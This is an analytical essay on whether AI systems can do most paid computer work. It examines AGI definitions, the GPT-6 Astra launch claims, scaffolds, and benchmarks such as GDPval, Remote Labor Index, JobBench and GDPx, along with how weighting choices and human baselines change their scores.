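# Whether AI can do the paid work people do on computers, measured against median workers and experts

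## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the wide range of intellectual work that people do, unlike programs that do one thing, such as play chess. Researchers and companies disagree about what qualifies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Economically valuable work is work that someone pays for.

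It is easier to test the narrower claim that current AI systems can do most of the paid work people do on computers as well as a typical worker does. This claim excludes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. It also sets the typical worker as the standard and requires AI only to match that worker, whereas OpenAI wrote "outperform".

The argument over such claims intensified on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a model it had built to operate ordinary software. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. It was unclear which definition he meant. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, paired the remark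 with the charter's sentence about economically valuable work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, paired it with a different definition, "generally smarter than humans", from OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

Brockman was not reporting a measurement. Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, because an earlier agreement with Microsoft had attached contractual consequences to AGI. Brockman replied that the contract no longer depended on the term and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used nearly the same words as Brockman not long before. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's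 new statement of principles gives AGI less weight than the charter did.

Others took the remark more seriously. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days later, his second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". By contrast, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a post from the business research firm Forrester, complains that independent critics keep changing the standard AGI has to meet. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that there would surely be "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails.

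### Ability and paid work

Walsh may well be right about the eight-year-old, but that point applies to a different kind of definition from the charter's. An AI that fails at an easy puzzle can still do an accountant's work, as long as accountants never need to solve that puzzle.

Many researchers define AGI by cognitive ability. *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay Todd wrote in early 2026, some months before Astra, collects several such definitions. Geoffrey Hinton's requires an AI to be at least as good as people at nearly everything they do with their minds. A 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others divides human-level ability into ten capabilities, including memory, speed and visual processing. On its scale, a human-level system scores 100%. GPT-5 scored 57%, near the human level in reading, writing and mathematics but far below it in memory. Google DeepMind's definition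 sets the level at a percentile of skilled adults. Other definitions are based only on economic results, not on ability or work. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mentions thresholds of $100 billion in profits and of 10% annual growth in world GDP.

The older idea of AGI included physical skill. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that this part was dropped once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. The definition narrowed to mastery of cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

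Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that an economic definition hides a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and the phrase favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. Her objection seems correct when pay is treated as a measure of intelligence, but it has less force against a claim that is only about paid work. It does mean that the measure changes over time. If a kind of work becomes so cheap that nobody pays a person to do it, it counts for less in the total, and the work that remains is by construction what AI does worse or more expensively than people.

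### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text until it can plausibly continue almost any text. Engineers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. By itself, it takes in text or images and produces text, so it cannot open a spreadsheet.

An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser, files and code. The scaffold, also called a "harness", is the ordinary software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. In each round, the scaffold sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs an action, such as a mouse click at certain coordinates or a few lines of code. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and starts the next round, until the model outputs a final answer or the budget runs out.

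Astra is an agent that uses a computer through the screen, as a person does. According to Franzen, Brockman argues for this design by saying that companies have spent years writing special connectors between AI systems and office programs, while every one of those programs already has an interface for a general-purpose user, the human employee. OpenAI's examples include filling in online forms, updating customer records and drafting a tax return from a wage statement.

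A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, the measured human performance with which an AI's result is compared. A score measures the model and the scaffold together, and changing the scaffold can change the score a lot. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports Astra's scores with two scaffolds. With a standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model writes down, Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum effort setting and 17.5% at its low setting. With a scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, it scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 98.0% at low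 effort.

This complicates any claim about what AI can or cannot do. Some enthusiasts hold that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only needs the right scaffold. Todd replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that in any case we don't have AGI until someone builds that system. That seems fair as a matter of definition. Still, the ARC-AGI-3 results are a reason to treat a low score as a lower limit on what the model could do with better software around it.

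### Tasks and jobs

A task is one piece of work with a result, such as reconciling a bank account or translating a contract. A job is the changing set of tasks one worker is responsible for. Because benchmarks consist of tasks, a high score does not by itself show that AI can do the jobs employers hire people for.

Most attempts to map the tasks in an economy start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It covers roughly 900 occupations and usually lists a couple of dozen short task statements for each. A bookkeeping clerk's list includes checking figures for accuracy, recording transactions and preparing financial reports. Workers in each occupation, or experts on it, rate how important each task is and how often it comes up. Because official wage and employment statistics use closely matching occupation codes, researchers can combine those statistics with the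 task lists to estimate how much a country pays for a given kind of work.

The lists leave out part of what a job involves. "Preparing financial reports" is one line in a database, but the clerk who does it has to know which manager wants which figures, notice that last month's invoice is missing, and adjust when the plan changes. If an AI can produce a good report from a complete set of figures, that is evidence about the task, but it is less clear how much it shows about the clerk's job.

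### Five choices in one sentence

OpenAI's sentence leaves five questions open, and anyone who builds a benchmark of paid work has to settle them, openly or by default: which work to test, which humans to compare the AI with, what counts as outperforming them, how autonomously the AI must work, and what share of the work counts as "most".

Someone who picks the tasks can get nearly any headline. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the model scored 95.9% on a benchmark of computer-aided design, 63.9% on OpenAI's internal database migration tasks and 40.9% on its internal data science tasks. These percentages come from different scoring rules, so they do not show that Astra is worse at data science than at design. OpenAI has a benchmark, GDPval, that samples paid work broadly, from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The announcement contained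 no GDPval score, as EconoTimes (2026) noted, so the "AGI era" claim had no published result on the test closest to the charter's wording.

The term "humans" is just as vague. Todd observes that beating randomly selected people is not very interesting, because employers hire people who specialise. ARC-AGI-3's human baseline comes from about 500 members of the general public. ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the players who completed each level, so the baseline excludes people who got stuck. Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels. This is a remarkable result about learning unfamiliar games, but it has no bearing on whether Astra beats a working paralegal. Differences in tools also affect the comparison. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code during the games, it warned that the human players had no equivalent tool.

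"Outperform" also needs a definition. On a strict reading a tie is a failure, although an employer choosing between two equally good reports would take the cheaper one. Judges can compare two pieces of work side by side, check the work against a list of requirements, or decide whether a client would accept it, and the same output can pass one of these tests and fail another. An average can also hide what an employer cares about most. In many offices, a worker whose reports are slightly dull is worth more than one whose reports are excellent nine times out of ten and disastrous the tenth. Some comparisons don't involve humans. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, and compared this with its own previous model, which scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

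OpenAI's description of Astra is more modest than the charter's phrase "highly autonomous". The agent fills in routine gaps by itself, asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user on "consequential decisions". Mia Glaese, an OpenAI researcher, said in the briefing Franzen attended that the company expects people to delegate more complex work while "directing the work at a much higher level". Asking is reasonable, since a good junior employee also asks before doing something irreversible, but somebody still has to know the answers. Most benchmarks provide a complete written brief and allow no questions, so they don't test the part of the work that consists of finding out what is wanted.

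The last of the five terms is the share. Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks, and an AI can do the seven routine ones, which together take up a third of the week. The AI can then do 70% of the work by count, but only 33% by hours. If the bookkeeper earns a good salary because of the hard tasks, the share by value is lower still. "Most" could also mean anything from 51% upwards. Todd reads the charter as requiring that people would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job, and judged in early 2026 that AI clearly did not meet that standard. Reading "most" as just over half of all tasks, by count, sets a far lower bar.

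### Whether AI can do it, whether it is cheaper, and whether it has replaced anyone

People who argue about AI and work often mix up three questions: whether an AI can do a task to the required standard, whether using it costs less than paying a person, and whether it has taken over the work. The answers can differ for the same task.

On ARC-AGI-3, ability and cost diverge. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. The run covered only part of the benchmark's 135 games, but even spread over all of them, that is about $139 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or between $13 and $18 a game. So the AI was more efficient in its moves than the typical successful player, but at least seven times as expensive. Nobody earns a living from these games, and prices for AI on office work look quite different, but the example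 shows that an AI can match human ability at a task without matching human cost. Todd includes cost in the milestone that matters for remote work, which is an AI that does most of the important tasks for the same cost as a skilled human or less.

Whether AI actually replaces workers depends on more than ability and price. METR says the effect on employment will also depend on adoption rates, how fast AI improves and regulatory barriers. A firm may need a licensed professional's signature, may keep its records in a form that AI agents can't use, or may simply not have adopted AI yet. The word "replacement" is best reserved for cases where the AI's output is used without a human doing the task, and "assistance" for cases where a human still does the task with AI's help. A lawyer who drafts twice as fast with an AI is being assisted, even if the firm later hires fewer lawyers as a result.

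The inference also fails in the other direction, because a company can replace people with an AI that does the work worse if the saving is large enough and customers put up with it. Steady employment and layoffs are therefore both weak evidence about whether AI can do the work. Todd worries about one version of this mistake, in which people accept that AGI is already here, see a fairly ordinary economy, and conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

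## Which tasks count as economically valuable work on a computer

To measure how much paid computer work an AI can do, researchers first have to turn the economy into a list of tasks. They choose a frame, which is the full catalogue of work they will draw from, such as the occupations in O\*NET or the job categories on a freelance website. They remove the work that people don't do on a computer. Far too much remains to test, so they sample tasks from it and then decide how much each task should count towards the total.

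### How the weights change the answer

The weighting step is the easiest to write down. Let *x* be 1 for each task the AI completes to the required standard and 0 for each task it fails. Let *w* be the share of all the work that the task stands for, so that the weights of all *n* tasks add up to 1. The score is the sum of each task's weight times its pass or fail:

Score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

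Suppose a company employs 50 support agents at $40,000 a year, 10 lawyers at $150,000 and 20 designers at $60,000. An AI can do all of the support work and none of the rest.

| Weighting | Support agents | Lawyers | Designers | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By headcount | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| By wage bill | 42.6% | 31.9% | 25.5% | 43% |
| Each occupation equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33% |

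Depending on the weights, the AI's vendor or a critic could truthfully say that it does most of the company's work or a third of it. Headcount is the right weight for estimating how many people hold jobs the AI can do. The wage bill comes closest to "economically valuable", since it is what the employer pays for the work. Weighting occupations equally doesn't reflect anything about the company, but a benchmark does this by default if its builders write the same number of tasks for every occupation and average the results.

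The example also assumes that an occupation passes or fails as a whole. In practice, researchers have to divide each occupation's weight among its tasks, ideally by the hours people spend on them. O\*NET doesn't record hours, so they use its importance and frequency ratings instead.

### Four frames

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together they make up about three quarters of GDP. The team assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, then picked the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. Retail trade ended up with four, so the benchmark has 44 occupations. People in those occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

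The quota per sector gives real estate a much larger share of the tasks than of the pay. Real estate is the largest of the nine sectors, at 13.8% of GDP, mostly because GDP includes rent, even the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Its five occupations, one of which is concierge, earn about $62 billion a year, or 2% of the total for all 44. But OpenAI's experts wrote 30 tasks for every occupation, five of them public, so real estate supplies 11% of the tasks. A concierge's task counts as much as a task for general and operations managers, whose total pay is 265 times that of concierges. GDPval uses wages to select occupations, but its average score is equally weighted, like the 33% in the table.

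In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 job categories on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They considered O\*NET but found it a poor fit for whole projects, because even its most detailed entries include tasks like retrieving information from electronic sources, which is part of almost any office job.

The advantage of this frame is that clients actually paid for most of the work. GDPval estimates dollar values by multiplying the expected hours by the occupation's median hourly wage. With real prices, Mazeika and colleagues can report the share of the money an AI earns as well as the share of projects it completes. In their first round, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, because it succeeded at cheaper ones. The drawback is that freelance projects aren't a sample of what employees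 do, since companies tend to contract out work that is easy to describe and hand over, and to keep the rest in-house.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object in *JobBench* that both of these frames are only about which workers an AI could replace. They start from what workers would like to hand over. In Workbank, an earlier survey, more than 1,500 US workers rated the O\*NET duties of their own occupation from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to do them. Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average above 3, ranked them by total wages and chose 35. They built tasks only from duties in those occupations that also scored above 3.

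Choosing tasks by what workers want to give away changes the tasks quite a lot. Reporters most want to give away checking reference material for facts. In the JobBench task for reporters, the AI therefore has to reconcile water-quality data, federal guidance and surveillance records from different years. In the GDPval task that Li and colleagues compare with it, the AI edits a story from an already assembled packet of sources.

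The newest of the four frames is a forecast of where AI companies will make money. *GDPx*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, has 206 tasks in eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading, law and "recursive self-improvement" (AI research carried out by AI). Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in the launch post, *GDPx*, that it is a mistake to build a general benchmark on GDP shares or O\*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the strongest models earn back their cost, so they left out government, real estate and insurance. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of Agents' Last Exam, another broad benchmark, and say that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable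 public models.

That is reasonable advice for anyone who wants to track the best models, but it doesn't help much with the claim that AI can do most paid computer work. An insurance clerk's work counts as paid work even if it isn't a good market for Anthropic. If a task isn't worth the price of Fable 5.2, a cheaper model may well be able to do it already, and the task should then count as work AI can do.

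### What counts as work on a computer

To decide which occupations are digital, OpenAI's team had an older model, GPT-4o, label each O\*NET task as digital or not, based on the task and the name of its occupation. They weighted the tasks by O\*NET's relevance, importance and frequency ratings, and counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its weighted tasks were digital.

A threshold like this includes or excludes an entire occupation. Registered nurses met it, and they are the second-largest occupation in GDPval by total pay ($323 billion), after general and operations managers. Few people would call nursing computer work, but GDPval has no physical tasks, so it tests only the part of the job that produces documents.

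Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) warn in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that a benchmark can sample a small part of an occupation and still be named after the whole profession. They propose labeling tasks by activity instead. They grouped O\*NET's task statements into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis and record-keeping. Under that scheme, updating a patient's chart would count as evidence about record-keeping, alongside similar tasks from banks and warehouses.

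Another way to avoid the threshold is to count every occupation in proportion to its digital share. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, do this for the whole US labour market, weighting once by employment and once by employment times median salary. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, compared with 71% in architecture and engineering and 70% in law. The management figure is probably too high for present purposes, because the language model that labelled the work could choose only "digital" or "physical", and a difficult conversation with an employee isn't obviously physical.

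Wang and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks with this map of work, using a language model to match the benchmarks' tasks to O\*NET. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and mostly agreed with them. The benchmarks are heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%.

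The paper attributes this to convenience, since researchers prefer tasks with clear written instructions and answers a program can check. It acknowledges that software skills are useful in many other fields. Still, much of the public evidence about what AI agents can do concerns programming, so an average over popular benchmarks doesn't represent the economy as a whole.

### Drawing the tasks

Even a good frame doesn't settle which tasks end up in the test. For GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own past work, and other experts in the same occupation reviewed them. The reviewers rated the tasks 4.4 out of 5 for representativeness. This is good evidence that each task looks like real work, but not that the tasks together match how people spend their week. The 220 public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that the team counted, or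 14%. An automated screen also flagged submissions that looked like only five minutes of work. This makes sense for a benchmark of substantial projects, but many office workers spend a good part of the day on tasks that short.

Mazeika and colleagues bought finished projects from freelancers rather than writing tasks themselves. They posted a job advertisement in each eligible Upwork category and paid the freelancers who answered an average of $41 per project. They added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. After cleaning, they had 240 projects from 23 of the 64 categories. The average project had taken a freelancer 28.9 hours, about the same as in a random sample of Upwork jobs.

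The projects match those on Upwork less closely in the type of work. Evaluators had to be able to open and judge every result in a web browser, which ruled out desktop applications and back-end programming. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, think this rule is why the benchmark leans towards things people can look at or listen to, such as 3D models, animations and music. They consider the benchmark's name too broad, because there is far more remote labour than the index contains, and they make the same criticism of GDPval's reference to GDP. They also wonder whether $41 was enough to get freelancers to supply realistic material, although the public examples looked reasonable to them.

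Benchmark builders often choose tasks according to what AI can do, which is a more serious problem for estimating AI's share of all work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories partly because AI could already complete many such projects, so they would provide little information. Excluding them is sensible for telling models apart, but it lowers the measured share of work that AI can do. Suppose writing made up 20% of a freelance market, and an AI could do all of it and 10% of everything else. The AI could then do 28% of the work in that market, but it would score 10% on a benchmark without writing.

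GDPx scores also don't show what share of a field's valuable work AI can do. GDPx was designed to be hard for the newest models, so its tasks come from the hard end of each field, and nobody knows what share of the field's working hours or pay they represent. At launch in early November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in law and finance. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%. Some models lose points because their safety filters block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

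JobBench filters tasks in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues ran several agents more than once on each candidate task and kept the task only if the agents together satisfied over 90% of its grading rubrics. They meant to remove criteria that nobody could meet, but the filter also removes tasks that are beyond every current AI.

Scores on JobBench are still low. The best of 36 combinations of model and scaffold, all using models released by April 2026, was Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, at 45.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% on JobBench, although OpenAI reported 83.0% for it on GDPval. JobBench's scattered, sometimes contradictory files surely make it harder, but the two benchmarks are also graded differently. GDPval's figure is the share of tasks on which the model's work beat or tied a professional's. On JobBench, an answer earns the points for a chain of reasoning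 only if it passes every check in the chain. An answer with one wrong step might therefore win a comparison on GDPval but lose most of its points on JobBench.

### Meetings, supervision and private data

All these benchmarks leave out much of an office worker's day. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or personally identifiable information. Yet five of its 44 occupations are first-line supervisors (of factory workers, police, office staff, shop staff and other salespeople), who together earn about $255 billion a year and whose work consists largely of talking to the people they supervise. GDPval can test whether an AI writes a good staff schedule, but not whether it can resolve a dispute between two employees over holiday shifts.

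The Remote Labor Index excludes work that needs a team or a conversation with the client, such as project management, tutoring and customer service. It also excludes most legal work, because that work contains personal data. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded types of work. JobBench omits real-time collaboration, processes that run for months and, deliberately, the duties that workers would rather keep. Wang and colleagues also found that interacting with others gets minimal coverage across all 43 benchmarks, even though it is part of most jobs.

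These gaps have different causes. Benchmark builders remove private data for legal reasons, but a company can solve that problem by giving an AI agent access to its files. Brand and Burnham suspect that removing such data makes the tasks somewhat simpler, and they note that an agent in these tests never has to keep a company's policies or strategy in mind. For meetings and supervision, lack of access may not be the only obstacle. AI might also be worse at them, and these tests can't show whether it is.

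Researchers can account for untested work by reporting a range. Suppose a benchmark's tasks represent 60% of the wages paid for computer work, and an AI passes 80% of those tasks, weighted by wages. The AI has then been shown to do 48% of all computer work. Its true share is 48% if it can do none of the untested work and 88% if it can do all of it. Quoting 80% for all computer work assumes that the AI would do equally well on the untested part.

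### When automated work loses its value

More than half the people in England once worked in agriculture. Very few do now, and machines do most of what those people did. But farm machines don't perform most of the economically valuable work in England today, because food became cheap and people now spend most of their money on other things.

The same thing can happen with computer work. Suppose the company above hands all its support work to the AI, and the cost of support falls from $2 million to $100,000, while the company still pays its lawyers and designers $2.7 million. The AI's share of the work is less than 4% measured by what the company now spends, but 43% measured at the old wages, even though the AI is the same in both cases. Economists face a similar choice when they measure inflation, because pricing the basket of goods people bought before prices changed gives a different answer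 from pricing the basket they bought afterwards.

There is a decent case for using the later weights. AI would then do most economically valuable work only if it did most of what people still paid for after the economy had adjusted. This standard is hard to meet, because AI would have to follow people into the work it couldn't do at first. It also avoids a problem with fixing the weights at those of some starting year. Under fixed weights, fifty years of ordinary software, each program taking over a little more, could eventually cover most of that year's work without anyone building a system that deserves to be called general.

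But the later weights can make an enormous change look trivial. Farm machinery accounts for a very small share of today's economy, and so do wigs. Someone in 1800 who knew only those shares might conclude that neither would matter much. Similarly, if AI one day did all office work for next to nothing, and people earned their living with their hands, AI's share of spending could be tiny. What people spend on something depends on how scarce it is, so spending is a poor guide to what a machine can do.

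Today's weights seem the better choice for judging whether current AI can do most of the paid work people do on computers, because that claim is about work people do now. But the weights need a fixed date. GDPval uses US wage data from May 2024. If OpenAI kept updating the wages while AI was pushing down pay in customer support, support work would count for less, and a wage-weighted score would fall just because AI had become good at that work.

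Mazeika and colleagues' "autoflation" measure handles falling prices well. It tracks the cost of completing a fixed bundle of projects when the buyer always uses the cheapest method that works. Suppose freelancers charged $100, $200 and $700 for the three projects in a bundle. An AI completes the first for $2 and fails at the other two. The bundle now costs $902 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 9.8%. A failed attempt counts as infinitely expensive, so the buyer still pays the human price for that project.

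A fixed bundle of tasks can't include kinds of work that don't exist yet. Mazeika and colleagues answer that AI differs from earlier machines. When electronic calculators replaced human ones, those workers could retrain for jobs that the machines couldn't do. An AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting", they argue, would probably have general enough skills to take up new jobs as they appeared. That may be right, but the argument depends heavily on the AI not having overfitted. Developers know which kinds of task the benchmarks contain and can train their models on similar ones, so a high score on an old bundle might partly reflect that training. Researchers could test this by drawing a fresh sample of paid work every year or two and scoring the same models on both the old bundle and the new one.

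## The median adult, the median worker and the expert as standards

A score on a set of tasks also depends on whose work the AI has to match. For example, most adults have never prepared a small company's annual accounts and wouldn't know where to begin. After a month's course, many of them could sort a year's receipts and produce a rough balance sheet. The median bookkeeper does this routinely, with occasional mistakes. An accountant with fifteen years' experience does it faster, and also notices when the owner has listed the family car as a delivery van. The best accountant in the country might do no better, because exceptional skill makes little difference to a small company's accounts.

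The example contains five possible standards. The median adult is the person in the middle of the adult population, usually untrained in the task. The median adult after training is that person after a fixed amount of preparation. The median worker is the person in the middle of those who hold the occupation. The domain expert is an experienced professional, normally well above the median worker. The best human is the person who does the task best.

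For most jobs, the median worker is harder to match than the median adult, and the expert is harder still, but the gaps vary a lot. A month's training probably closes most of the gap between the median adult and the median worker in simple data entry, but almost none of it in contract law. Experts also aren't better at every task. A senior consultant may well be worse at formatting slides than the junior who does it every day.

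### Why workers beat the median adult

Employers select people and then train them. If only the fifth of adults with the most aptitude for bookkeeping became bookkeepers, the median bookkeeper would have more aptitude than 90% of adults before any training. Real selection is much less precise, because people also choose jobs for the pay or the commute. Still, employers turn away some of the people who would be bad at a job, and some of those they do hire quit.

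Training usually matters more. The median adult in Britain or America could not translate any of a Japanese contract, so even the worst professional translator of Japanese would do better.

An AI that reached the median in every occupation would therefore be unlike any person. A person who needed only three years to reach the median in each occupation would take 132 years to work through the 44 in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that researchers shouldn't equate AGI with human-level AI, because humans are not general intelligences. Mazeika and colleagues similarly use their freelance benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, to compare AI with the remote economy, which combines many people's specialised skills, rather than with one well-educated person.

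Matching the median worker in every occupation seems a reasonable standard for AI. An employer who needs accounts prepared and a contract drafted hires a bookkeeper and a lawyer. To take over both pieces of work, an AI has to compete with both of them, even though neither could do the other's job.

The same thing happens with mental abilities, where few people reach the median on every one. If people were scored on ten abilities and the scores were independent, one person in 1,024 would reach the median on all ten. Real abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would do so.

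### Who proposes which standard

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they cover. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" (called "Virtuoso" in earlier versions of the paper) the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than everyone. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn that rating. In September 2023 the team rated ChatGPT "Emerging" overall, but "Competent" at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code.

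Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the standard depends heavily on who counts as skilled. Their example is that English writing should be measured against people who are literate and fluent in English, a group that includes nearly every adult in an English-speaking country. The 50th percentile of that group is close to the median adult, while the 50th percentile of people who write English for a living is a median worker. Their definition doesn't specify which group to use.

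The paper is inconsistent about which group it compares AI with. It rates DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But most people can't draw, and the paper's own rule requires an "Expert" system to beat 90% of those who can.

Morris and colleagues think the definition in OpenAI's charter best fits their "Exceptional" level, which would mean the 99th percentile. That seems too strict, because an AI can replace a worker if it does the job as well as that worker, and half of all workers are below the median. METR also sets a high bar in its briefing, defining "AGI" as AI that can do the great majority of non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses both standards, calling AI at the average human level "weak" AGI and AI at or beyond expert level "full"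 AGI.

DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), instead proposes comparing AI with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high school. The people and the AI would get the same instructions, response format and tools. Researchers would work out what percentage of the sample the AI beats on each of ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition.

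This standard is a little above the median adult. Burnell and colleagues chose it as a compromise because they want to reflect the full range of human ability but also the knowledge that people usually get from formal education. They say that such tests don't replace trials on real work. For example, their framework isn't meant to show whether a person with a high-school diploma and an average memory can run a payroll.

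*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. Its test has ten equally weighted parts, adapted from tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues set a high standard for their well-educated adult. Their sample questions on general knowledge cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient Greek sculpture. Many people with good degrees would miss all three. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to measure "human-level AI", which they distinguish from "economy-level AI", and don't try to measure paid work. They say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

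Sam Altman's version, the most quoted and the most confusing, describes AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker". The phrase resurfaced in the press in 2023, but it goes back at least to Altman's interview with the investor Reid Hoffman, published as *AI for the Next Era*. The podcast directory Chartable dates the recording to August 2022, and Video Highlight's summary of the video, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, includes the definition. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*, Altman added that this coworker could do anything you would be happy to have a remote colleague do, including "learning how to go be a doctor" or a very competent coder. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the comparison with median humans "a bit offensive".

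The bigger problem is that the median human couldn't get most of these jobs. Miessler, in *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, points out that the median IQ is 100 and guesses that a competent coworker in demanding knowledge work needs about 120. An IQ of 120 is roughly the 91st percentile. IQ is a crude way to choose a programmer, but Miessler is surely right that the words "that you could hire" change the meaning of "median human". On the most sensible reading, Altman was describing a median worker who can also retrain for other occupations. Such a worker would be harder to match than the median worker in any one job.

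*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects all such comparisons as a basis for theory. It argues that "human level" has no fixed reference point because people differ in education, culture and tools. The phrase is vague, but a more specific comparison avoids most of the difficulty. "The median American payroll clerk, on these fifty payroll tasks, with the usual software" is definite enough to test, though it would be no use in a formal theory.

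### Should most people meet the standard?

These proposals reflect a dispute about what the word AGI is for. One side starts from the fact that people are the standard example of general intelligence. Almost everyone would fail a definition that demands everything any human can do, because it would demand the abilities of Einstein. People on this side think such a definition is no longer about general intelligence. They also worry that a milestone set at genius level will always look far away to the public, even when AI has already passed much of the population.

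Their opponents reply that the term AGI was never meant to describe an average person. For years people read about AGI in connection with enormous benefits and dangers, and most humans can't do the things that would bring those about. A definition that most humans meet therefore leaves out what made the idea important.

Matching the median adult at a computer shows very little about whether an AI can do paid work. Suppose an AI can do everything the median adult can do at a computer without training, such as writing emails, comparing insurance quotes and filling in forms. By the first side's definition this is general intelligence, which seems reasonable. But a firm looking for a bookkeeper would turn the AI down, as it would turn down the median adult.

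An expert standard is right for judging some consequences of AI but not others. If the consequence at issue is faster science, the standard has to be an expert one. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, would have no use for an AI that designed drugs at the level of the median adult. Customer support, by contrast, employs a great many people, most of whom could have done some other job, and an AI that matched them would have large effects without doing anything the average person couldn't learn.

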